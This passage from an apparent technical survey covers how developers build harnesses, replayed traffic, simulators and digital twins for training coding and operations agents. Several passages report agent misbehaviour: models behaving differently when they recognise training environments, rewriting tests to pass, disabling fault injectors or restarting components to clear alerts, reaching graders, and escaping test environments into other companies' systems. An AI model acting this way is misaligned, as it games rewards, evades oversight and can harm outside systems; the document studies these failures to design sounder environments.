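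The model trained with extra tools did slightly better in the plain harness than the model trained there, so specialisation did not hurt performance in this test. This was an easy case for transfer, though, because the extended harness still included the plain one's shell.

Cursor's own benchmark results provide less controlled evidence. Composer 2 started from the open model Kimi K2.5, which solved 65.1% of SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness. Composer 2 solved 73.7%, an apparent gain of 8.6 points. But Kimi's developer had reported 73.0% for the original model in its own setup, and the gain over that figure is only 0.7 points. Much of the improvement on this benchmark may therefore have come from learning to work in Cursor's harness. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Composer 2 scored about 11 points above even the developer's figure for Kimi K2.5, so training taught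 it more than how to use the harness.

Developers choose settings that suit their own models, which weakens these comparisons. Rival models also don't always score lower in Cursor's harness. GLM-5, another open model, scored lower on SWE-bench Multilingual but higher on Terminal-Bench in that harness than its developer reported.

AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, which covers the first Composer model, gives the example of semantic search. This tool improved Composer's score on questions about a codebase by a relative 23.5%. Nearly every model in Cursor's harness benefited from it, but Composer benefited especially, which Cursor attributes to practice with the tool in training. We can't tell how much of the 23.5% came from that practice and how much from simply having a useful tool, because there is no comparison with a copy of Composer trained without it.

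### How much the harness matters without retraining

The case for matching the harness in training depends on how much changing it affects a finished model, and the measured effects vary a great deal. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, collects published scores for the older model GPT-4o that range from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the harness. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with a harness of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a far more elaborate one.

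Strong models may cope better with unfamiliar tools, but developers have also trained recent models on many more agent sessions. The harness's effect also depends on the size of the context window. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model a window of only 20,480 tokens and found that changing the harness configuration raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. With a wide window, the model solved a similar number of tasks under both configurations.

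The harness can change how many tokens an agent uses even when it hardly changes the success rate. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. In two of the harnesses, the agent also had a different copy of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy and the grader then crashed.

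### Training on many harnesses

Developers who want a model to work in any harness can vary the harness during training. KAT-Coder's team changes the format of tool calls, how the harness shortens the conversation, and how much planning help it gives. The model trains in a minimal harness, which gives a clean signal, and in complete products such as Claude Code and Codex. The team also rewrites tool names and output formats in its training data, and adds failed commands and cut-off outputs so the model learns to recover.

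When someone else's product serves as the training harness, it returns the conversation as text, and converting that text back into tokens may split words differently than the model did. Training would then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. This mismatch occurred in about 40% of samples from sessions of around 200 turns. The team now passes all traffic through a gateway that keeps the exact tokens.

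Xiaomi instead builds small harnesses from interchangeable parts, so it can vary one feature at a time. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model in four of them, then tested it in those four and in three harnesses not used in training: Codex, Claude Code and mini-swe-agent. Scores rose in all seven harnesses on all three sets of coding tasks. The average gain was 4.6 points in the training harnesses and 2.8 points in the other three.

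The same experiment suggests that supervised examples may do more than reinforcement learning to reduce a model's dependence on its harness. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model scored 24 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. Supervised training on sessions generated by Xiaomi's larger models cut the gap to 7 points, and reinforcement learning in four harnesses did not change it further. This fits Laguna's use of outside harnesses in the supervised stage.

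Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on recorded rollouts from four harnesses and tried two ways of calculating how much better or worse than average each rollout was. One compared rollouts only within the same harness. The other compared all rollouts of the same task across harnesses, so a rollout could look good partly because its harness made the task easier.

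The two versions improved on the starting model by 0.48 and 0.77 points in the four training harnesses, and neither showed a clear gain in a fifth. Average success differed by 7.13 points between the best and worst training harnesses. The model's mix of actions, such as searching, editing and testing, changed at least 59 times as much between harnesses as it did with training.

This model's weakness probably explains some of the contrast with Xiaomi's result. It solved only about 2 to 9% of tasks, depending on the harness, so it had few successes to learn from. Le and colleagues also replayed a fixed set of rollouts instead of generating new ones as the model improved, although refreshing the set once made no clear difference. Neither study trained a matching model in a single harness and tested it across the same range of harnesses, so we don't know how much of Xiaomi's transfer came from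 variety and how much from extra coding practice.

### Whether to specialise

Cassano argues for specialising models completely. A model's weights have limited capacity, and Cursor cares only about software engineering in its own product, so it wants to use all of it for that work. He says this lets a smaller, cheaper model compete with much larger ones. Some tools are also hard to describe in a prompt, and training can teach a model to use them well without a long explanation.

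The results above support training in the product's harness, but they don't show that a model must get worse in other harnesses to do well in that one. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the specialised model lost no performance in the simpler harness. Cost is a stronger argument for Cursor's choice, since a company with one product gains little from paying to train its model in other companies' harnesses.

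A company that controls both the model and the harness can also adapt each to the other. Tang and colleagues noticed that their model ran fewer tests as training went on, despite reminders, so they had a tool run the tests automatically. Continuing to revise the harness in the second half of training added 2.0 to 4.6 points over leaving it unchanged.

A company that sells its model to other developers can't train inside the software that users run, because it doesn't control those developers' harnesses, so it has more reason to train on several. Even a single product keeps changing, so some variety in tool names and message formats seems an easy precaution. Training on many harnesses first and the product's own last, as Laguna does, seems a sensible default, though nobody appears to have tested it against the alternatives.

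### When a model can tell that an environment is artificial

Cassano gives another reason for copying the user's computer as closely as possible. He says a model can sometimes detect whether its environment is fake or real, and "it has different behaviors during RL than in production". In a fake environment, it may try tricks it has learned to use there for a better reward.

The policy depends on everything in the context, so if a trick is rewarded only in environments with some recognisable feature, training can link the trick to that feature even if the model doesn't understand that it is in training. The feature might be a placeholder user name, an empty database or an unusual network setting. The model could then exploit weak tests in training and behave differently on a customer's machine, where that feature is missing.

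Cassano's remark is anecdotal, but it affects how far developers can trust their tests. Cursor runs CursorBench on Anyrun, the platform it also uses for training. Cloud Agents run there too, so for them the benchmark is close to real use. But a model that recognises Anyrun could behave differently on a user's laptop than it did in the benchmark. A developer could check for this by comparing how often the agent takes suspicious steps, such as rewriting a test to make it pass, in training and in live sessions.

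A matching harness removes some of the signs that an environment is artificial. Anygress's hidden redirection removes another, although an agent that inspected the machine's certificates could still find the added certificate. Other signs lie outside the harness. A Datadog account with no history, or a customer database with twelve tidy rows, would look artificial even if the agent's tools matched exactly.

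## Recording service traffic and replaying it to agents

Record and replay means saving a real service's requests and responses and later serving the saved responses to an agent. A developer can use it to copy part of a Datadog account with months of history, which would be hard to fake. The agent then works with real data, and its mistakes can't reach the live service.

Replay also protects training from changes in the service. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) re-tested the public APIs (interfaces that let one program call another) in an older benchmark and found that only 44.4% of calls still worked. If a rollout fails because a service has gone offline, the low score doesn't reflect the agent's choices.

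### One log query, step by step

Suppose an engineer investigating failed payments asks the logging service for the payment service's errors. A recorder between the engineer's tools and the logging service saves the request and the response, then removes access tokens and passwords. Personal details in the log lines need separate treatment. But deleting a secret can break the recording. If a login returns a token that later requests must include, the recorder has to put the same placeholder in the login response and the later requests.

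Later, an agent in training sends almost the same request:

| Field | Recorded request | Agent's request | What the replay server does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | payments | payments | Compares it |
| Filter | level:error | level:ERROR | Converts it to lower case, then compares it |
| Time range | 14:00 to 15:00 | Last hour | Converts it to fixed times, then compares it |
| Request ID | 8f2c | d901 | Ignores it |
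| Access token | Placeholder | Dummy token | Ignores it |

This normalisation turns both requests into the same key, and the server returns the response saved under that key.

The time range needs the most care. The environment's clock has to show 15:00 on the day of the incident, or "last hour" will refer to a different period. If the server ignored the range, an agent that asked for logs from before the fault would get logs from after it. Ignoring too few fields is also a problem, because a single request ID left in the comparison would prevent every match.

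Kar, Bachmann and colleagues at Apple automated this work for websites in *Weblica* (2026). An agent browses a site while the system records all the traffic. The system then plays the session back, finds the requests that no longer match the recording, and identifies the fields that changed. It writes rules for matching that site's requests, and stand-in replies for traffic that doesn't affect the page, such as analytics. Finally, it replays the session with the network off and keeps it only if the agent still completes the task. The team built 15,600 recorded environments this way.

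### Requests nobody recorded

A recording contains the requests that one person or agent made, but a learning agent makes different ones. It might search a different service, choose a narrower time range or look at metrics instead of logs. Reinforcement learning depends on this variety, and each update to the model changes its requests further.

If each call has a probability h of matching, and matches are independent, a rollout of n calls stays fully covered with probability hⁿ.

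| Calls with a match | 20-call rollout covered | 100-call rollout covered | Eight 20-call rollouts all covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 85% |

The last column matters because GRPO and similar algorithms compare several attempts at the same task. Even when 99% of calls are matched, four in five groups contain at least one rollout with an unmatched call, so gaps in the recording may cause some of the differences in score.

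In practice, misses cluster because an agent that leaves the recorded path tends to stay off it. More rollouts are therefore fully covered than the table suggests, but most of them resemble the recording.

StableToolBench shows how much coverage depends on which agents' requests filled the cache (the store of saved responses). The final cache held 164,980 responses. When Guo and colleagues re-ran agents whose earlier runs had helped fill it, about 97% of calls matched a saved response. With newer models, 76 to 91% matched, depending on the model and how it searched for a solution. At 76%, only about 0.4% of 20-call rollouts would have every call matched.

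The size of a cache doesn't reliably predict how many calls it will match. An earlier version with 91.6% of the final entries matched only about 35% of calls, presumably because the missing entries came from agents similar to those tested. A cache that covers a model's calls well at the start of training could therefore cover them poorly a few thousand updates later.

Developers can improve coverage by querying a system systematically instead of recording one person's session. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for incident diagnosis in *Cloud-OpsBench*. They caused 754 faults in a real test cluster running two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service. After confirming that each fault had taken effect, they ran 12 diagnostic tools on the services, machines and files involved and saved the results. The saved responses averaged 599 per fault for the shop and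 1,708 for the ticket service, and took up less than 10 megabytes per fault.

In one case, the agent knows only that payments are failing. It has to find out which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from that list and request its logs, which show a database rejecting writes. An agent that starts with the wrong service still gets real logs, because the sweep covered that service too.

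A sweep works when each tool accepts a limited set of arguments, such as the name of a service. A free-text log search can take too many different queries for this, so it is better to save the raw logs and run each new search on them. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) builds tasks from read-only telemetry (the measurements a running system emits) and recomputes its tool outputs from the stored data in this way. The agent can then word a query in any way, as long as the answer is in the saved data.

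### Why writes are harder than reads

Searching the logs doesn't change them, so a saved response stays correct however often the agent repeats the search. But a write changes what later responses should contain. If the agent opens a support ticket and then lists the open tickets, the saved list won't include the new one. The agent could reasonably conclude that its request failed and open another.

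*CTE-Bench* (2026) tests this by changing one action in a recorded sequence and scoring predictions of the responses that follow. Replaying the original responses scored 75.7% on one of its measures and 0% on another. Replay gets many later responses right because they don't depend on the changed action, but it can't predict the ones that do.

One remedy is to match the agent's whole history as well as its latest request. *TVCACHE* (Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) reuses a saved tool result only if an earlier rollout made the same sequence of calls up to that point, so the environment must be in the same state. Up to 70% of calls matched, and the median tool call time fell to as little as about a seventh of what it had been, with no loss of reward. But this cache speeds up tools that the agent can still run. If the developer has only a recording, such strict matching would cause more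 misses, because even swapping the order of two read-only calls can create a new history.

Websites avoid part of the problem because much of their behaviour runs in the browser. *WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds environments from web archives, which are files that preserve a site's pages, scripts and network responses. An agent can pick a date or edit a spreadsheet cell in these environments because the page's own scripts handle the change. If an action needs something missing from the archive, the replay server shows an error.

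Their training results provide little evidence about learning from recordings, though, because the training used synthetic pages packaged in the same format as the archived real sites. Reinforcement learning on these synthetic pages raised a large Qwen model's score on the archived sites by about 4 points, from 48.8%.

### What to serve when nothing matches

Returning an error is the simplest fallback and never puts false data into a rollout, but the error needs a distinct message. Cloud-OpsBench returns an error or an empty result for queries outside its recordings, and an empty result can mislead an agent. Wang and colleagues point out that missing logs from a failed component are a real clue, which agents sometimes overlook. If logs are sometimes missing only because nobody saved them, training could teach an agent to ignore that clue. A message such as "this query is outside the recording"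 prevents the confusion but reveals that the environment is artificial.

Approximate matching can answer requests that differ slightly from the recorded ones. *Firefly* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning, where 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. If a request differs in a minor detail, such as asking for CSV where the recording has JSON, a model rewrites the saved output. If the difference changes the meaning, the agent gets an error. The format was broken in 0.65% of the rewritten JSON responses, but a valid format doesn't guarantee correct content.

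*GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel planning, handles misses more loosely. It finds the eight most similar saved calls and has a model write a plausible response based on them. This could be risky for log queries, because requests for different hours look almost identical as text but need different answers. GroupTravelBench keeps the invented responses out of its main cache and logs each miss so that researchers can send the request to the real service later. StableToolBench, by contrast, stores simulated responses alongside real ones, so its match rates don't show what share of the responses agents received were real.

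A small state model can handle simple writes by tracking what the agent has changed. If the agent opens a ticket, the server stores it and adds it to the recorded ticket list when the agent next requests that list. Each further rule about permissions, sorting or notifications needs its own code, and eventually the developer has built a working copy of the system. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) builds such copies of 244 websites.

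Weblica's second type of environment provides the closest experiment on whether saved state helps training. A coding agent writes small websites that save changes in the browser, such as items added to a shopping cart. Kar and colleagues trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded sites and another on these synthetic ones, then measured the percentage of tasks each completed on live websites.

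| Test | Before training | Recorded sites | Synthetic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (varied websites) | 28.6 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 24.1 | 35.8 | 34.2 |
| WebTailBench (less common tasks) | 21.8 | 30.2 | 33.5 |

Both copies improved on live sites, although supervised training on 51,700 successful sessions probably accounted for part of the gain. The copy trained on synthetic sites did better on two of the three tests, perhaps because an agent learns more where its actions have lasting effects. The tasks also differed, so the experiment doesn't show how much those lasting effects helped. Training on both types of site brought no further gain. *MintAct* (2026), a later agent with access to both types, took all 10,000 of its web tasks for reinforcement learning from synthetic sites.

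### Having a model invent the response

A language model can answer any request, including those missing from the recordings, but its answers may be false. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter simulator on 95,272 requests and responses from public APIs, including some synthetic examples. They scored how closely its responses matched the real ones in meaning, with 100 as a perfect match. The simulator scored 89 to 94 on APIs from its training data and 70 on unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o, with no special training, scored 53 to 56 on the first group and 63 on the second.

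GPT-4o did worst on invalid requests, scoring 36 to the trained simulator's 94, so an agent practising against GPT-4o might not learn that its calls were malformed. In a test on 158 queries, agents succeeded about as often with the trained simulator as with the real APIs, but clearly less often with GPT-4o as the simulator.

*ParaAgent* (2026) combines several of these methods to train agents. Fixed rules reject invalid calls, a cache supplies known responses, and a model trained on 241,949 real request–response pairs answers the remaining calls.

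The simulator built by Guo and colleagues receives only the current request and the API's documentation, so it can't take an earlier write into account. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) sets out a fuller version of the problem, in which a model draws each response from

ôₜ₊₁ ~ Q(· | hₜ, aₜ, D)

where hₜ is everything that has happened in the rollout so far, aₜ is the agent's new action and D is the set of recorded sessions. Since hₜ includes the agent's own writes, the model at least has the information it needs to keep later responses consistent with them.

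Responses also need to be consistent across rollouts. If the same query returns a useful log line in one rollout and nothing in another, the training algorithm will credit the agent for luck. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping a table of past calls and responses for each task and including it in the simulator's prompt.

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that invented responses can be useful for training even when they are false. An agent learning to use a weather service has to choose the right tool, city and date, then read the result correctly. It can practise all of this with a made-up temperature. The paper cites ZeroSearch, in which agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter model simulating a search engine did about as well as agents trained with real search. Agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator could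 do better.

The argument is weaker for diagnosis. If a simulator generates each service's logs separately, the logs don't come from a single fault that the agent could learn to trace. The simulator would at least need a description of the fault and a record of everything it had already shown the agent.

### DreamGym

DreamGym replaces the whole environment with a model. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained this model on recorded steps from public datasets, each with a written explanation of why the action led to the result. During a rollout, the model receives the task, the history and several similar past steps. It generates reasoning about the agent's latest action, then predicts what the agent would see next and whether the agent has earned a reward. When the agent passes a task only some of the time, the model also generates new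 variations of that task.

The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO. WebShop is a shopping site, ALFWorld is a simulated household, and WebArena is a set of self-hosted websites.

| Practice during reinforcement learning | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 steps in the original environment | 66.1% | 79.8% | 6.1% |
| Simulated steps only | 68.3% | 71.0% | 12.7% |
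| Simulated steps, then 5,000 original steps | 72.1% | 82.4% | 11.2% |

Training in simulation alone roughly matched training in the original environment on WebShop, scored almost 9 points lower on ALFWorld and doubled a very low score on WebArena. The WebArena comparison favours DreamGym because that environment is slow and hard to reset, which makes ordinary reinforcement learning difficult. The third row is more useful to a developer with limited access to a real system, because on WebShop and ALFWorld, 5,000 steps in the original environment after simulated practice beat 80,000 without it.

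Even when an agent trains on simulated steps only, the method needs real data, because the simulator learned from recordings. On WebShop, a simulator trained on only 10,000 recorded steps was enough to train an agent to a success rate above 50%. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulator's reasoning, a Llama agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%.

Because the same model also assigns the reward, its errors can do more harm than a wrong log line. If it wrongly rewards an action as completing a task, the agent will learn to take that action.

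### How replay can mislead training

An agent can choose a good approach and still fail because nobody recorded it. Suppose an agent can diagnose a fault from logs, which succeeds 60% of the time on the real system, or from request traces, which succeeds 90% of the time. The recording covers every log query but only half of the rollouts that use traces. If every uncovered rollout fails, the success rates in training are

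logs: 0.60 × 1.0 = 0.60

traces: 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45

Training would then favour logs, the worse method on the real system.

The developer could leave out any rollout that hits a gap instead of scoring it as a failure. In this example, the remaining trace rollouts would succeed at the correct rate of 90%. But if 95% of calls have a match, this discards 64% of 20-call rollouts. Leaving rollouts out also doesn't help with an approach that the recording never covers, because the agent would get no reward for discovering it.

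Gaps in the recording can also reveal the answer. An engineer who has solved an incident probably made most of their queries near its cause. If only those queries return data, an agent can learn to try services at random until one responds. Recording a systematic sweep of queries across services largely prevents this, because healthy services respond too.

Rewards for individual steps can also penalise valid approaches. Cloud-OpsBench checks whether an agent collected enough evidence for its diagnosis, and it accepts several routes to the same fact. Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 correct diagnoses that this check had marked incomplete. In five of them, the agent had established the cause by a sound route that the annotators hadn't listed. That is a small error for a benchmark, but in training the check would penalise an agent each time it used such a route.

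### Evidence from company systems

There is little public evidence of training on a company's own replayed traffic. Weblica used public websites, and Firefly used real APIs but not a company's internal traffic. Cloud-OpsBench staged its faults in a test cluster and used them only for evaluation. Internal systems may be harder, since they often have poor documentation and no public examples for a simulator to learn from. The drop from about 90 to 70 on unfamiliar APIs gives a rough idea of how much harder.

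Recorded traffic could reduce that penalty. Guo and colleagues trained their simulator further on about 110,000 saved calls from StableToolBench. Its BLEU score, which measures word-for-word overlap with the real responses out of 100, rose from 27.1 to 84.9 on held-out calls from the same collection. A company with a large archive of its own requests could try the same, then use read-only tasks to compare the agent's success on the simulator and on the real service.

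## Building working copies of company systems

A working copy of a company system carries out each action an agent takes and updates its own records, so the agent can see what happens when it closes a ticket or gives someone access to a file. A recording can show those results only if someone took the same action while it was being made.

The real system could do this too, but it's a poor place to practise. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tests agents on 281 tools from a production catalogue. It points out that live tools limit the rate of requests, that an agent might change real customers' data, and that many tools have no isolated test version.

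### Staging clones and digital twins

A staging clone is a second copy of the company's actual software, usually with masked or synthetic records. Cursor's second backend, which it uses for training, is close to this. A digital twin is separate software that imitates the original's behavior and keeps its own state.

The choice often depends on who has the code. A company can clone an order system it wrote itself, but not Slack or Okta (which manages employees' accounts and logins), because only the vendors have that code. For those it needs a twin or a test account with the vendor. Anyone can clone open-source software, and *SaaS-Bench* (2026) runs 23 such business systems in containers, fills them with realistic data and resets them before each task.

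A clone has the original's quirks from the start, including undocumented ones. But it may need nearly as much computing power as the original, which gets expensive when hundreds of rollouts run at once. A twin can run on much less, though it has only the behaviour its builder knew about.

### Interfaces, permissions and records

The developer first chooses which services to copy, and it makes sense to base that choice on the tasks the agent will do. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online retailer of computer parts in which every record and tool exists to support some task. A large simulated company is of little use if most of its data never affects what the agent should do.

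The interfaces come next, and coding agents can now largely write them. StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, has twins of Okta, Jira (a ticket tracker), Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team gave a coding agent a service's full public API documentation and had it write a self-contained imitation. The team also aimed to make each twin compatible with the service's popular public client libraries. If a library written for the real Slack can create a channel and read messages on the twin, the twin matches Slack in at least those respects. The three-person team had working twins of about half a dozen services within three months of forming.

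Permissions are easy to leave out of a copy because it works without them. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of imitation web applications for training agents, deliberately has no sign-in and replaces features such as payment processing with fixed stand-ins. This simplifies training, but an agent that is never refused has no reason to check what it is allowed to do. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) includes permission rules, such as one that lets only team owners create private channels.

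The copy then needs records. In a staging clone, the developer can mask real records but has to replace each name the same way in every system. If one employee becomes "User 12" in the ticket system and "User 90" in the identity service, the agent can't tell that they are the same person. In a twin, people usually invent the records. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 164 database tables, and an average task draws on about 3,400 rows. More than 160 people worked on it for about four months. Its 1,150 tasks cost about $100 each, or about $115,000 in total.

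Invented records also tend to be too tidy. Corecraft therefore includes conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and a search tool that returns at most ten results without indicating that there are more. When Mehta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for all of a product's orders in November, the search returned ten, going back only to the 18th, and the model reported them as the full list. A twin that returned every order at once would not have exposed this mistake or given the model a chance to unlearn it.

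### Records from failed companies

Palazzolo's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* describes startups that build copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel to produce training data. Copying an application doesn't supply the years of arguments, half-finished tickets and changed plans that a real company accumulates, so some environment builders now buy these records from companies that are closing down.

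Gizmodo, drawing on a Forbes investigation, reports that defunct companies are selling their emails and Slack messages for as much as hundreds of thousands of dollars. The transcription company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, Jira tickets and emails, according to the Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, arranged the sale. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure has since launched Asset Hub, a marketplace for these archives that is supposed to anonymise the data before a sale. *Whale Fall* also cites a report by The Information that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces.

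Turning an archive of messages into an environment takes much more work. If someone writes "I've fixed the permissions", the builder has to work out what the permissions were before and after. Most of the sellers are small technology companies that failed, so their records may be a poor guide to work at a hospital or a large bank. No published experiment seems to have compared agents trained on bought records with agents trained on invented ones.

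### A ticket system and an identity service

Suppose a developer has built twins of a company's ticket system and its identity service. Ticket 418 is a request to let Dana, who has just joined the finance team, view invoices. Company policy allows this only if her manager has approved it in the ticket.

The agent should read the ticket, look up Dana's manager in the identity service, and check that the approval came from that person. It should then add Dana to the group "invoices-read" and close the ticket. Before each rollout, the developer restores both databases from the same snapshot. Otherwise an earlier rollout might already have given Dana access, and differences in score would partly reflect the starting state.

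Afterwards, a program compares the databases with the expected result. The table shows two attempts. In the second, the agent also added Dana to "invoices-admin", which lets her change invoices.

| Check on the final state | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Dana is in "invoices-read" | Pass | Pass |
| No other access has changed | Pass | Fail |
| Ticket 418 is closed | Pass | Pass |
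| No other ticket has changed | Pass | Pass |

These checks accept any order of steps, and an agent can't pass them just by reporting success. But if the reward is the share of checks passed, the second attempt earns 0.75 despite a serious security mistake. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026), a test built on twins of five office services, gives harmful actions negative scores, down to −1. An agent that does nothing gets 0.

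The final state also doesn't show whether the agent checked the approval, since an agent that grants every request would pass this task. The developer therefore needs a matching task in which only a colleague has approved the request and the agent should leave Dana's access unchanged. EnterpriseOps-Gym has 30 tasks that an agent should decline, and the best model in the original study declined them without side effects 53.9% of the time.

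Its checks can be as specific as the label on an attached article. In another task, the agent has to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer. Policy requires the label "suggested" on any article found by automatic search. In one attempt, the agent labelled the article "resolution" and sent no email because it never looked up the customer's email address. Two short database queries detected both mistakes.

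### Comparing the copy with the original

To find out whether a twin behaves like the original, a developer puts both in the same state, sends them the same requests and compares the answers. For the identity service, the results might look like this (the behaviour is invented):

| Request | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Add Dana to a group | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Add her again | Succeeds, changes nothing | Returns an error |
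| List a group of 340 people | Returns 200 and a link to the rest | Returns all 340 |
| Add Dana using a read-only login | Refuses | Succeeds |

The last difference is the most harmful, because training on this twin would reward the agent for ignoring its permissions. The developer should also read the data back after each write, since a service can return a success message without making the change. The developer should send the requests to a test account on the original service so that the comparison doesn't alter real records.

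*MIRAGE* (2026), which tests simulated services, distinguishes two standards for a match. The looser one requires the same status codes, field names, value types and nesting. The stricter one also requires correct values. If the twin gives the wrong person as Dana's manager, its answer can still meet the looser standard, but an agent relying on it would reject a valid approval.

Li and colleagues give the most detailed account of such testing. They captured 169 requests and responses from real accounts on Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, and wrote 328 tests to compare their twins with the originals, including the side effects of each change. They found and fixed 11 recurring types of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services, so even careful builders working from good public documentation had evidently missed a lot.

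*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared all 14 of its simulated tools for the messaging service Lark with the originals, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Before each comparison, it recreated the original's state in the simulation, because a twin that lacks a particular user will return an error even if its logic is perfect. The weaker simulator in this comparison tended to return generic error messages instead of Lark's specific ones.

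StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* describes checking each twin against the live service until no more differences turn up, but gives no figures. The strength of this evidence depends on how many requests are tested and how they are chosen. If a twin matches the original on 300 requests drawn at random from agents' work, the developer can be 95% confident that it differs on no more than about 1% of such requests (3 divided by the number of requests tested). A 1% rate would affect about 18% of rollouts that make 20 calls, and the rate may rise as training changes the agent's requests.

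### How copies go stale

A digital twin that matches the real service today may not match it in six months, because vendors rename fields, change limits and add required steps. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), which describes a system that generates imitation services automatically, lists this drift and complicated sign-in procedures as the main remaining gaps between its services and real ones. It argues that neither affects the core skill of using tools, which depends on the interface. That is reasonable for a test of general ability, but an agent that will work in one company's systems could learn calls that no longer work if it trains on an outdated interface.

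The remedy is to rerun the comparison tests on a schedule and rebuild whatever fails. A staging clone is easier to keep current if the company installs each new release on it, but its records still become outdated, so a clone filled last year has no tickets about this year's products.

Some differences between the copy and the real system will remain, so a developer can also vary the environment. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) borrows this idea from robotics, where developers randomise friction or lighting in a simulator so that the real world is more likely to fall within the range of conditions the robot trained in. For tool-using agents, it varies the wording of requests and tool descriptions, adds irrelevant tools and introduces temporary errors. ClawEnvKit deliberately makes a quarter of calls fail.

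### Keeping the copy away from live systems

If a developer copies a company's settings along with its software, the staging clone may contain passwords and addresses for live services. A cloned order system could then charge real cards or email real customers. To prevent this, the developer needs to replace every password, send outgoing email to a dummy inbox and block other outside connections.

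A twin has no such settings, but the agent usually also has a shell and may find another way out. This is more likely in training than in ordinary testing, because the agent tries unusual actions over thousands of rollouts and training reinforces any that raise the reward. In ClawsBench, agents with full instructions took unsafe actions at a rate of 7 to 33%, depending on the model and harness. On live accounts, some of these actions would have been irreversible. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed incidents in which agents left test environments and reached other companies' systems, and that these may lead to formal EU investigations.

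The developer also has to keep the agent away from the grader, where it could find the answers. In early runs of *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test on large business databases, the Python sandbox didn't isolate the agent from the machine that ran the evaluation. Later runs used containers without network access, and each login could read only the data for its own task.

### Environments for operations work

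Agents that keep software running need a copy of it that they can break and repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) installs real cloud software with simulated users, then injects a fault for the agent to diagnose and fix. The applications are public demonstrations, such as a train-ticket service, so the environment doesn't copy any one company's systems. But the databases and the system that manages the containers are the real programs.

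How the developer creates a fault affects what the agent can learn. Many testing tools create symptoms, such as dropped network traffic, that can only be fixed by switching the tool off. Clark and colleagues instead introduce defects the agent can correct, such as a wrong port number. They also hide the tool that injects the defects. In two earlier environments, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent could find the program causing the fault and disable it. The agent could also "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in ITBench by repeatedly restarting components until the alert cleared. An agent trained on those problems might learn to restart components instead of fixing the cause.

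Real systems also constantly produce harmless disturbances. When Clark and colleagues added two of these every five minutes, the share of problems that Claude Code both diagnosed and fixed fell from 60.7% to 53.7%. For Stratus, a specialised agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 54.8% to 39.6%. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even after finding evidence of the real fault. In a copy without these disturbances, the first anomaly usually is the fault, so training there could reinforce this habit.

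Harder faults made a bigger difference. Without added disturbances, Claude Code fully solved 60.8% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but only 28.2% of the problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors or two faults at once. No agent suggested checking the disk in the disk-error problem.

### Which copies train models

Most of these systems test finished agents, but StrongDM's twins test software that coding agents write without human review. The software manages permissions across several services. Simulated users work through scenarios on the twins, and StrongDM measures the fraction of runs that would probably satisfy a user. Coding agents also write the twins, so they could misread the documentation the same way for both, and the product would pass despite the error. Comparing the twins with the live services guards against this.

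Malay and colleagues compare EnterpriseOps-Gym with a dozen earlier benchmarks, including CRMArena-Pro, which covers workflows in Salesforce, and TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software startup. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) bases its tasks on workflows from the automation company Zapier. *StarHarness* (2026) uses a finance set from AutomationBench that spans 47 simulated applications. It also uses 40 problems from ITBench in which the agent has to find the cause of a failure.

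| System | What it copies | Size | Use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Twin Universe | Okta, Jira, Slack, three Google services | 6 twins | Testing software | – |
| ClawsBench | Slack and four Google services | 44 tasks | Testing agents | 39–64% success |
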